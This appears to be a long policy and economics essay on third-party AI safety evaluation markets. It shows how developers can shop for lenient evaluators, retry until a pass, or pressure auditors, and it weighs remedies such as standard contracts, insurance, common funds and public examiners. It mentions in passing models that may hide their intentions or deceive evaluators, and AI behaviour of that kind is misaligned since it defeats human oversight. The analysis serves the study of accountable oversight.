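The 100-developer example can be changed to show the same effect. Suppose buyers accept a risk of at most 5% and know that a group of well-regarded developers has unsafe models only 7% of the time. They would refuse these models if nobody had examined them, but would accept those that pass the lenient evaluator, because only 4.4% of those are unsafe. Developers from the general group must go to the strict evaluator, because the lenient certificate leaves a risk of 13.3%. The lenient evaluator therefore has the safer clients, and anyone who treated choosing it as a sign of an unsafe model would suspect the wrong companies. Unsafe models in the trusted group would still pass more easily than they would with the strict evaluator.

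Developers can also end up with a lenient evaluator without looking for one. A company under pressure to release wants an answer quickly, and an evaluator can provide one by running fewer tests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks, notes that auditors may also give a broader assurance than they can justify because they don't know about particular risks, don't know how to test for them or lack the capacity to test rigorously. A developer that chose on price and speed would tend to select such auditors, even if no one intended to hide a problem. The effect on screening is the same as if the developer had deliberately shopped for a lenient evaluator, but misconduct would be much harder to prove.

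### Trying again until one passes

A developer can get a lenient result from strict evaluators by asking several and showing only the result it likes. Suppose that each evaluator passes 20% of unsafe models and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of n evaluators passes an unsafe model is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% with one evaluator, 49% with three and 67% with five. The chance rises even though no evaluator has lowered its standard, and even if each publishes accurate figures about its own false passes.

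Thorsten Broecker analysed this problem in a 1990 model of bank lending. Each bank runs an imperfect test of whether an applicant will repay, and a rejected applicant goes to the next bank, which doesn't know about the rejection. Later banks therefore see a worse pool. If 100 developers behaved this way, 20 of them with unsafe models, and each evaluator passed 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, the first evaluator would reject 8 safe models and 16 unsafe ones. Two thirds of the models that reached the second evaluator would then be unsafe, and 94% of those that reached the third.

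A bank that lends to these applicants loses its own money, so it has a reason to raise its interest rate or stop lending. An evaluator keeps its fee even if the model later causes harm, so it has no comparable reason for caution unless it can lose its licence or be sued. In this respect, the market for evaluators is more fragile than the lending market in Broecker's model.

Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* shows how such a search affects the value of favourable results. His example is a scientific journal, whose authors can run many analyses and submit the ones that support their hypothesis. If the journal requires a fixed number of favourable analyses, false hypotheses become more likely to meet the requirement as analyses become easier to run. In the limit, the editor learns nothing from a submission that meets it.

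The 100-developer example shows the same pattern. When each developer visits one evaluator, 5.3% of the models that pass are unsafe. The share is 10.9% when each can try three evaluators and 14.4% when each can try five. With enough attempts it rises to 20%, the same as if no models had been evaluated.

The effect reverses if developers must show every result and every result must be a pass. An unsafe model then passes with probability 0.2ⁿ, which is less than 1% with three evaluators. The cost falls on developers of safe models, since a single false fail is enough to block them. A majority rule does better than either extreme, as this table of my­thical evaluators with independent errors shows:

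| Evaluators | One pass is enough | A majority must pass the model | All must pass the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of unsafe, 90% of safe | 20% of unsafe, 90% of safe | 20% of unsafe, 90% of safe |
| 3 | 49% of unsafe, 99.9% of safe | 10% of unsafe, 97% of safe | 0.8% of unsafe, 73% of safe |
| 5 | 67% of unsafe, nearly all safe | 6% of unsafe, 99% of safe | 0.03% of unsafe, 59% of safe |

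The number of evaluators a developer uses is a poor guide to how well anyone has checked its model. Five evaluators could be much better or much worse than one, depending on whether the developer can hide failing results.

Real evaluators' errors are unlikely to be independent. Evaluators may use the same public tests, read the same documents from the developer and examine the same final version of the model. If one misses a hidden behaviour, the others may well miss it too. Suppose the evaluators always agree on half of all unsafe models and err independently on the other half. The chance that at least one of five evaluators passes an unsafe model then falls from 67% to 44%. If they agreed on every unsafe model, the chance would stay at 20% however many evaluators the developer tried.

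When evaluators share blind spots, a developer gains little by shopping among them, but the public also gains little from a second opinion. Under the same half-and-half assumption, requiring all five evaluators to pass a model lets through 10% of unsafe models, compared with 0.03% if their errors were independent.

Sekeres points to a further problem that stricter disclosure rules don't solve. His results assume that the hypothesis and the list of reasonable tests are fixed in advance. An author who can choose these after seeing the data can still be selective, by choosing what to test rather than which results to report. An AI developer could do the same by deciding which risks to ask about, and then truthfully publish every result.

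Emmanuel Farhi, Lerner and Tirole used a 2013 model to explain why certifiers might help to hide rejections. Sellers fear the stigma of a public failure, so a certifier that keeps failures private can attract more applicants. Under some conditions, sellers first apply to a demanding certifier that doesn't publish rejections, and go to an easier one if they fail.

If all 100 developers did this with the original strict and lenient evaluators, and the evaluators' errors were independent, an unsafe model would have a 64% chance of passing at least one evaluation, compared with 60% if only the lenient evaluator existed. Buyers who could not tell the two certificates apart would therefore be less protected than if there were no strict evaluator.

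Buyers who could tell a strict certificate from a lenient one could treat the lenient one as a warning, even though the strict evaluator's rejection was secret. Most developers with safe models would already have passed the strict test, so 58% of the models with only a lenient pass would be unsafe. A developer could claim that the strict evaluator was too busy or too slow, and buyers would need some way to check.

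A developer may seek a second evaluation because its model failed a test and it has since fixed the fault. This is screening rather than shopping, because the developer has corrected the model, and evaluation should encourage it. However, an outsider who sees only the final pass cannot tell whether the model was repaired or passed by luck. Repeating the failed test with new questions would help to distinguish the two, but a pass from a different evaluator on a different test would not.

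Selection can also inflate scores when nobody issues a pass or fail. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 how this could happen to credit ratings even if every agency was honest. In their model, each agency's rating is correct on average but has some error, the issuer of the security publishes the most favourable ratings, and investors don't account for the unpublished ones. If two ratings have independent, normally distributed errors, the higher one is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the truth.

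Issuers have more incentive to shop for ratings when the ratings differ more. Rating agencies would give nearly the same rating to a simple asset, so its issuer would gain little from a second opinion, but they could disagree widely about a complex one. If this carries over to AI, shopping should be a smaller problem for well-understood tests, such as whether a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests, than for judgments about whether a model might be hiding its intentions. Published results would then be least reliable for the judgments on which the public most needs an independent opinion. The closest example of this kind of shopping in AI is Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena.

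### Pressure on the evaluator

An evaluator that can detect a problem must also be willing to report it. In 2012, Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled rating agencies that weigh the fee from a flattering rating against the damage to their reputation if the investment later fails. In their model, the issuer pays only for a rating it decides to use, and some investors take ratings at face value.

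In a simplified version for AI, an evaluator expects $1 million in future fees from a developer and will lose them if it fails the developer's model. If it passes the model and the public later learns that it ignored a serious fault, it will lose $10 million of other business. An evaluator that cares only about money will pass the model if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If a boom doubles the future fees, that threshold rises to 20%.

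Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found that credit rating agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms and when more investors are trusting. They also found that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the issuer can choose to buy only the more favorable rating. These results concern finance, but AI evaluators currently work in a booming industry and often examine rare dangers that may never come to light. Under those conditions, evaluators are least likely to suffer for softening a report.

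OpenAI's promise that payment doesn't depend on results removes only part of this pressure, because it cannot guarantee the evaluator another contract.

Evaluators that take no fees can face the same pressure through access, because a nonprofit whose reputation rests on testing the newest models has a lot to lose if a developer stops inviting it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier studies that found auditors lack shared standards. Without such standards, an evaluator can soften a report in small ways that outsiders would struggle to detect, such as describing a failure as an area for further work.

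Pressure can also work through an evaluator's staff and owners. Ball expects his licensed bodies to recruit some of their experts from AI companies, and warns that these experts may have a direct or indirect financial stake in the companies they examine. Bova and colleagues suggest that AI companies may buy start-ups that enter the market as private regulators. Founders who hoped for such a sale would have a reason to stay on good terms with every potential buyer, even one that had never been a client.

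The closest thing to an experiment on this question in AI is an October 2026 simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, in which six AI companies compete for customers over 40 rounds. It compares a market with an independent evaluator to one where the evaluator is a business that charges the companies it scores. In the business version, companies can pay to submit several attempts and publish the best, and those that pay get early information about how new tests will score them.

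The researchers ran the simulation in two ways. In 30 runs, companies followed fixed rules, and the market was more concentrated with the fee-taking evaluator. A standard concentration index, which ranges from near 0 to 1 for a monopoly, rose by 0.041, though chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. In two other pairs of runs, a language model made the companies' decisions, and the index fell by 0.029, which could easily be noise with so few runs.

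The researchers had also hypothesised that the change would move customers towards companies that invested in safety. One company in the language-model runs gained 8 percentage points of market share on average, but the share of its budget that went to safety fell by about 2 points, and average safety spending across the market fell slightly. The company gained market share because it was well placed to use the extra submissions. The gap between published scores and what customers experienced widened in both pairs, as one would expect when companies can publish the best of several attempts, but only by about 0.01.

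The simulation is even weaker evidence about lenient evaluators than its sample size suggests. It has only one evaluator, so companies can't switch to another, and that evaluator never decides to soften a finding. Scores rise because companies can pay for more attempts and better information. The simulation therefore tests the effect of repeated attempts more than the effect of pressure on the evaluator, although it is presented as a model of evaluator capture.

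An evaluator without competitors would not necessarily be more informative. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier with a monopoly may earn the most by revealing almost nothing. Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and that they assume any product without a certificate is worth 0. The certifier charges just under 1 and gives every product the same certificate regardless of quality. Buyers then pay 1, the average quality, for a certified product. Every seller buys a certificate because it would otherwise receive nothing, and the certifier keeps almost all of what buyers pay.

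In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, whereas Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro feared the opposite from a second rating agency. Much of the difference arises because Lizzeri's buyers know each certifier's disclosure policy and draw the right conclusions from it, while some of the investors in the ratings model believe whatever rating they read.

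## The case for limiting the choice or giving it to someone else

AI evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker behind two new state laws on AI auditors, has pointed out that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). People who share her concern disagree about how much control developers should lose over the choice of evaluator. The mildest proposal would only set the terms of the contract, while the most far-reaching would have government examine the riskiest models itself.

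| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer that the developer picks | The insurer, out of premiums |
| Common fund | The fund | The fund, out of developers' contributions |
| Assignment | A regulator or accreditation body | Possibly a central fund |
| Public examination | Government, which may do the work itself | Government, with fees from industry |

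### Standard terms for every contract

Brundage and colleagues would let developers hire their own auditors, but on standard terms. Developers now negotiate each contract separately and confidentially, and the public sometimes never learns who the evaluator was. A standard contract would set a minimum for access, independence and reporting, so a developer could no longer favour an evaluator for accepting only a few days of testing or giving the company a veto over publication. Auditors would also choose their own methods and could widen an audit when they found something unexpected, making it harder for a developer to keep a dangerous subject out of it.

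Under the plan proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers and could not accept fees that depend on their findings. People who moved between an auditor and a developer would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Many qualified people own such shares or have recently worked for a developer, so the plan allows exceptions. For example, a recent employee could answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor while someone else leads the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor might then be a front for the subcontractor, and they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

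Auditors should also avoid relying on one client for a large share of their income. Other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but so few companies build the most advanced models that AI auditors may struggle to meet it. If five such clients paid an auditor equal fees, each would provide 20% of that income. To keep each client's share at or below 15%, the auditor would have to earn at least a quarter of its income elsewhere.

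Standard terms stop developers from bargaining over conditions, but a developer can still choose the evaluator with the weakest tests. In the 100-developer example, the strict evaluator could still pass 10% of unsafe models and the lenient one 60%, even if both signed identical contracts. Brundage and colleagues also accept that an auditor paid a fixed fee still faces pressure to please its client. They suggest a public tracker that lists each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. Outsiders could then see when a developer changed auditors after a bad report, though not when it dropped an evaluator after an informal trial.

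To deal with weak auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the paper's many co-authors, has since argued in AI Frontiers that a public body able to second-guess private evaluators would need the expertise that governments supposedly lack. The same objection applies to the nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues' partial answer is that a nonprofit could pay more than government does, but its experts would still have to be at least as good as the people they checked.

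### Letting an insurer choose

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would pick an insurer, which would assess the risk with its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator. Because the insurer pays when the developer harms other people, it loses money if it underestimates the risk, though it also loses the client if it overestimates the risk. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, which it could do without judging whether any model was safe.

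Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when electrical faults burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, much as AI developers pay evaluators. He thinks this works because the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it might hurt. Like Scholl, he expects little help from AI customers, because a cyberattack by a model could hurt people who have never used it.

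The 100-developer example shows why the proposal is attractive. Suppose an unsafe model leads to $100 million in claims on average and a safe one to none. If all 100 developers bought coverage from an insurer that used the strict evaluator, the insurer would break even by charging $2.7 million for models that pass and $69 million for models that fail. With the lenient evaluator, the break-even premiums would be $13 million and $83 million.

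| Expected premium | Insurer with the strict test | Insurer with the lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a safe model | $9 million | $15 million |
| Developer with an unsafe model | $63 million | $41 million |

Developers with safe models now prefer the strict test, while those with unsafe models prefer the lenient one. The insurer that uses the lenient test therefore gets only clients with unsafe models. Their claims far exceed their premiums, so the insurer has to raise its prices or improve its tests.

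Insurance may not stop the release of an unsafe model, because a developer that expects to earn billions might pay the $69 million premium and release it anyway. Weil expects insurers to continue cover only if the developer fixes problems, and this condition matters more for screening than the premium does.

The example also assumes that insurers can buy a good test. If they couldn't tell safe models from unsafe ones, they would have to charge every developer $20 million. If insurance were voluntary, developers with safe models would not buy it, and the premium for the rest would rise to $100 million, as in Akerlof's car market. If it were compulsory, developers with safe models would have to stay insured, but they would subsidise the others, and no developer could lower its premium by being careful.

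The CSIS think-tank analysis *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats this lack of information as the most fundamental failure in insuring businesses that use AI. It argues that insurance against hacking took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers needed to discipline their clients. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful, because insurers that once relied on annual questionnaires now scan their clients' systems continuously. But a scan finds weaknesses that are visible from outside, and much of what an AI developer knows about its model cannot be seen from there.

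Weil answers that insurers would charge more for whatever they could not assess. Buck described how evaluators lose credibility if they assume the worst about a secretive developer. Insurers could avoid this problem because they can charge more for secrecy without claiming that the model is dangerous. Trout adds that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely people use its products, would discourage excessive activity. Such premiums would not reward one developer for being more careful than another of the same size. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* concedes that insurers who cannot model a technology's risks cannot effectively encourage good behaviour.

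Developers can also shop for insurers. If a developer's expected claims are $100 million, and five insurers estimate them with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20 million, the lowest estimate will be about $77 million on average, and the developer will take that offer. The winning insurer loses money, so it has a reason to add a margin to its next quote, but it learns slowly if claims are rare. Trout gives a somewhat encouraging example from nuclear power, where insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That was the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years.

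The most direct way for a company to shop for an insurer is to own one. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, which Trout considers too dependent on their parent companies to check them. Solvency rules would not exclude a well-funded subsidiary, so a law requiring insurance would have to exclude it explicitly.

Insurance is weakest against the largest harms because policies cap what the insurer pays. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. An evaluation that cost $2 million and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the insurer would not buy it because it would save only $500,000.

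Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor once losses exceed what it can pay. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and he would keep targeted public oversight of extreme risks. Developers could also share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Each would then have a reason to complain if a rival used a lax evaluator. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and monitoring, would reduce extreme risks. This is plausible for break-ins and escapes, but less convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because smaller claims may never give an insurer a reason to run them.

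Trout expects ordinary insurers to exclude catastrophes. He proposes that developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, with premiums based on each member's risk. No single company would control its board, and members would pay for one another's accidents. If that failed, government could require developers to have cover and create a joint pool to provide it. Trout works for an AI insurer called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but he finished the research before he joined. The company helps fund the institute that Brundage founded, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

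Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs, could raise more money than insurers can. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that each developer should pay these investors a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, similar to a credit rating. Someone would still have to choose who compiles the index, and if developers did, they would again be choosing their own evaluators, which is the problem insurance was meant to solve.

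### A common fund or a regulator

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators. It suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. A developer could not pick a lenient evaluator or replace a strict one, and an evaluator would not lose a client by reporting a fault.

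Developers might influence the fund instead. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money, and they want industry to help write the criteria for evaluators. As safeguards, they propose an independent nonprofit administrator, a say for civil society, rotation of evaluators between companies, and a protected way for evaluators to report interference. These measures might well prevent one company from steering its own assessment, but companies could still threaten to leave a voluntary fund. If one of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat.

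Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay for the audit. They also want an oversight board to monitor auditors and set the scope of their work. The board could decide whether auditors must rotate, and it could ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. All results would go into a register, at least in summary, so a developer that later passed an audit could not hide an earlier failure.

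Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator assign private auditors to AI companies, but none of the ten third-party audit systems they surveyed in the United States works this way. In six of the systems, which range from children's products to nursing homes, the audited company picks and pays an accredited private auditor. In the other four, a regulator is in charge and public officials do the audits. The case for the proposal rests instead on studies of what happens when companies choose their own auditors, and on a randomised trial among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

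Raji and colleagues cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. That is a reason to rotate auditors, but auditors also learn how a company works over time, and a replacement has to start again. Frequent rotation could easily do more harm than good for AI developers, whose systems are complicated and change often.

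A developer could still restrict what an assigned evaluator sees, so assignment also needs standard terms of access. Raji and colleagues consider the lack of access to data and systems the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing.

### Government examiners

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where harm to outsiders could be severe, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. By the same logic, Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or auditors they appoint, to run the tests for critical AI risks that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, most security checks and tests that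 need only a model's inputs and outputs.

This would prevent developers from shopping among evaluators where the risks are most dangerous, while leaving them some choice elsewhere. The paper's comparison shows how governments have divided the work but does not measure which division caught more faults. The paper assumes that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's risks. It describes publicly appointed auditors as potentially independent but notes that many have conflicts of interest because they also work as consultants.

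Staffing is the main practical objection. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of people if AI risks remained critical and few companies built the models. They scaled the staff of other regulators to the size of the AI industry, a method they admit is rough. Scaling from 1,200 medical-device staff gives 100 to 200 people, while scaling from 40 nuclear cybersecurity staff gives 1,250 to 2,000. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff by early 2026 and that its American counterpart had far fewer resources.

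Raji and colleagues thought in 2022 that fully public inspection was unlikely in the near term because government lacked the capacity, but they were considering algorithms of all kinds, including those that screen tenants and job applicants. The task is smaller for the most advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government could assess them faster and more independently than a private auditing industry built from scratch. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies gain expertise by doing audits and call on approved outside experts when demand rises.

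A public examiner can still be ineffective. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. A developer with something to hide would therefore gain by cooperating slowly. A government may also want a favourable result, for example to help a national company. Brundage and colleagues address a similar risk for their oversight body by letting several governments appoint and remove its board members.

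### What assignment gives up

Taking the choice away from developers can deprive buyers of information, even if whoever chooses instead is honest and competent. In the earlier case where buyers pay twice as much for a strict pass, every model with a strict pass is safe, because only developers with safe models choose the strict evaluator. If a regulator instead sent half of the safe models and half of the unsafe ones to each evaluator, 2.7% of the models with a strict pass would be unsafe, as would 13.3% of those with a lenient pass. Buyers who accept a risk of at most 5% would then refuse every model with a lenient pass, including about 39 safe ones whose developers could not choose the strict evaluator.

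Random assignment could still improve screening. It would catch 13 of the 20 unsafe models, compared with 8 when developers choose in this way. But if demanding buyers had already led every developer to choose the strict evaluator, which catches 18, random assignment would make screening worse. It helps most when buyers are undemanding, and it does not make a bad evaluator on the list any better. A regulator could preserve some of the information conveyed by developers' choices by assigning one evaluator and letting developers also hire a stricter one, as long as the second result could not replace the first.

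A regulator may also send a model to an evaluator with the wrong expertise. For example, one evaluator might specialize in biology and another in deception by AI models, with each finding 90% of the faults in its own field and 30% of those in the other. A developer that knows where its model is weak can choose the right specialist, who has a 90% chance of finding the fault, or try to hide the fault by choosing the other, who has a 30% chance. Random assignment gives a 60% chance either way, so it finds more faults than letting developers choose only if more than half of those with faulty models would choose the wrong specialist on purpose.

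Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. This would help where the regulator knows which risks to worry about, but the developer often knows better. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists as subcontractors. A team with both specialists would find 93% of faults if their errors were independent, whatever the developer knew or wanted. But this would use two evaluators for one model, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations in this field probably have only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

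## Whether those who rely on audits can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones

A developer gains from passing a strict evaluation only if somebody values that more than passing a lenient one. People who expect developers to signal safety by choosing strict evaluators assume that buyers can tell the difference, while people who expect developers to shop for leniency assume that buyers can't. In a real market only some buyers will know the difference, so which kind of evaluator developers choose depends on how many do.

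### How many attentive buyers it takes

In the 100-developer example, suppose that every buyer accepts a strict pass, but a share s of buyers reject any model with only a lenient pass. Suppose also that every buyer is worth the same to the developer. A developer with a safe model has a 90% chance of selling to everyone if it chooses the strict evaluator, and a 98% chance of selling to the remaining share, 1 − s, if it chooses the lenient one. It prefers the strict evaluator when 0.90 exceeds 0.98(1 − s), so when s is above about 8%. A developer with an unsafe model prefers the strict evaluator only when 0.10 exceeds 0.60(1 − s), so when s is above about 83%. The threat of revoking the lenient evaluator's licence had the same two thresholds, because a certain loss of 8% of sales reduces a developer's expected sales as much as an 8% chance of losing them all.

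| | 5% of buyers reject a lenient pass | 50% reject it | 90% reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with safe models choose | Lenient | Strict | Strict |
| Developers with unsafe models choose | Lenient | Lenient | Strict |
| Unsafe models that pass, of 20 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Safe models blocked, of 80 | 1.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Unsafe models that attentive buyers accept | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsafe models that other buyers accept | 12 | 12 | 2 |

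Between the two thresholds, attentive buyers protect only themselves. They buy only models that the strict evaluator has passed, all of which are safe. The other buyers choose among 72 safe models and 12 unsafe ones, so their risk of getting an unsafe model is 14.3%. This is slightly higher than the 13.3% they would face if nobody paid attention, because the strict evaluator blocks more of the safe models.

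Unsafe models can also harm people who buy nothing. If a single release can cause a disaster, the risk to these people depends on how many unsafe models pass. That number stays at 12 whether 0% or 80% of buyers are attentive, and falls to 2 only when attentive buyers make up more than 83% of the market.

Moderate attention from buyers does more good when developers haven't tested their models. A developer that thinks its model has the average 20% chance of being unsafe expects to pass the strict evaluator 74% of the time and the lenient one 90% of the time. It switches to the strict evaluator when s exceeds about 18%, and if its model is unsafe, the strict evaluator will probably catch it. Attentive buyers can therefore improve the screening of careless developers at a much lower s than is needed to affect dishonest ones.

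The lower threshold is easy to reach. A single government or large company that accounted for a tenth of a developer's revenue could move the developer to the strict evaluator by refusing to accept passes from the lenient one. Reaching the upper threshold would take nearly the whole market, unless an intermediary decided for many buyers at once. For example, if a cloud platform refused to host models with a pass from the lenient evaluator, the effect would be the same as if all its customers had become attentive.

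### What investors noticed

Buyers of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had good reasons to read credit ratings carefully. Many were professionals, they had a lot of money at stake, and all the agencies used similar grades. If these buyers couldn't spot a lenient rating, ordinary users of AI would be unlikely to spot a lenient evaluation.

There is some evidence that investors could tell which credit ratings were likely to be lenient. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared mortgage securities sold by large and small issuers. Large issuers bring a rating agency more business, so the agency has more reason to please them. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers, which suggests that they partly discounted the ratings. The prices of the large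 issuers' securities later fell more than those of the small issuers' securities. The discount may therefore have been too small, although riskier securities often fall further in a crisis even when investors have priced them correctly.

These investors could see who the issuer was and guess how much influence it had, without knowing whether any particular rating was inflated. Buyers of AI could make a similar guess about an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer, but only if they knew where that income came from.

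It was much harder to see how an agency had reached a particular rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. A CDO pools loans or other debts and divides the income among classes of investors, paying the safest class first. The agency's computer model calculated how much of each CDO deserved the top rating, AAA, and Griffin and Tang compared this with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

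The agency gave a larger AAA share than its model implied in 84% of cases, and the average difference was 12.1 percentage points. The riskiest deals received the largest increases. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest results, the share was 85.3% with almost no adjustment. An investor who saw only the final ratings would have thought these deals much more alike than the model implied.

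Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the experience of the CDO's manager or by protections such as insurance, which could have justified an adjustment if the agency's model left them out. CDOs with larger adjustments also later suffered more downgrades. Before April 2007, they found, only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs met the agency's own default-risk standard for that grade. They estimate that if the agency had followed its model and standards, AAA classes would on average have been rated BBB, eight grades lower. At the usual difference in yields between the two grades, that would have made the 916 CDOs worth about $86 billion less.

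That sum measures how much the ratings could have misled investors who took them at face value. The study tested the ratings rather than investors' beliefs, so it does not show how many investors did so. It does show that they lacked information about the gap between the agency's calculation and its conclusion, which was the most useful evidence of leniency. Issuers were better informed, since they had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating.

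Investors could at least see how many agencies had rated a security, which gave them a rough clue. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009), CDO classes that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. An issuer with a single rating might have shown only the best of several opinions, but it might also have wanted to save a fee. Benmelech and Dlugosz call their evidence of ratings shopping suggestive.

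People often cite Arthur Andersen's loss of clients as proof that the market punishes lax auditors. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron's audit. Andersen had audited more than 2,000 listed companies, but by the end of August it had stopped auditing any. Jan Barton found in a 2005 study that clients tended to leave sooner if they had more analyst and press coverage and more large institutional shareholders. This fits the 100-developer example, in which developers respond to the buyers who pay attention.

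But Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence than it seems. After prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, even clients who thought their own audits were excellent had good reason to leave, because Andersen might not survive to do the next one. To avoid this problem, Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich looked at the share prices of Andersen's other clients in January, just after the firm admitted destroying documents. The prices fell, as they would if investors had begun to doubt those companies' accounts. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree later argued that other news on the same days could explain the fall. Even if Chaney and Philipich were right, investors reacted only after a huge public failure, so the case is no evidence that they could have recognised lax audits from Andersen's reports beforehand.

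An evaluator can be popular even when readers cannot judge its work well. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models companies that know their own value and can pay to publish a report, which investors read with some error. If investors read every report perfectly, they would price the weakest company that published at its true value. When they make errors, they partly confuse it with the better companies that published, so they price it higher. Publishing also lets it avoid the suspicion that falls on companies that stay silent. Under some conditions, almost every company therefore buys a report that is expensive and hard to interpret. Bertomeu and colleagues use this to explain why companies pay for widely criticised ratings of their environmental and social record. If the same holds for AI, almost every developer could be evaluated while readers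 learn little from the results. Bertomeu and colleagues also find that controls on the quality of ratings may lead fewer companies to volunteer for them.

Sellers may even prefer certificates that buyers struggle to interpret. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ran laboratory markets in which two sellers with hidden product quality could buy a certificate and decide whether to show the result. Sellers earned more when the certificates contained random errors than when they were accurate, especially when the products were close in quality. Accurate certificates show buyers that such products are similar, which forces the sellers to compete on price, while errors make one product look better than the other. Their theory predicts the opposite for buyers who care only about average quality, so the result depends on how buyers feel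 about disappointment. The errors were also random, not skewed toward leniency. Still, a few leading developers with similar models might have little interest in paying for a system that helped buyers compare them accurately.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality. Each of 330 people recruited online made 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned about 10 cents for every right answer, including those from the AI systems.

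Good systems were right 90% of the time. Bad ones, which the researchers call lemons after Akerlof's paper, were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right, but they got a new set of systems every time, so they couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others, with partial disclosure, also saw an accuracy score for each system. All good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, just as an AI model can do well on a public test and badly in use. One group, which had nine lemons among its ten systems, had full disclosure. It also saw a score for the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty.

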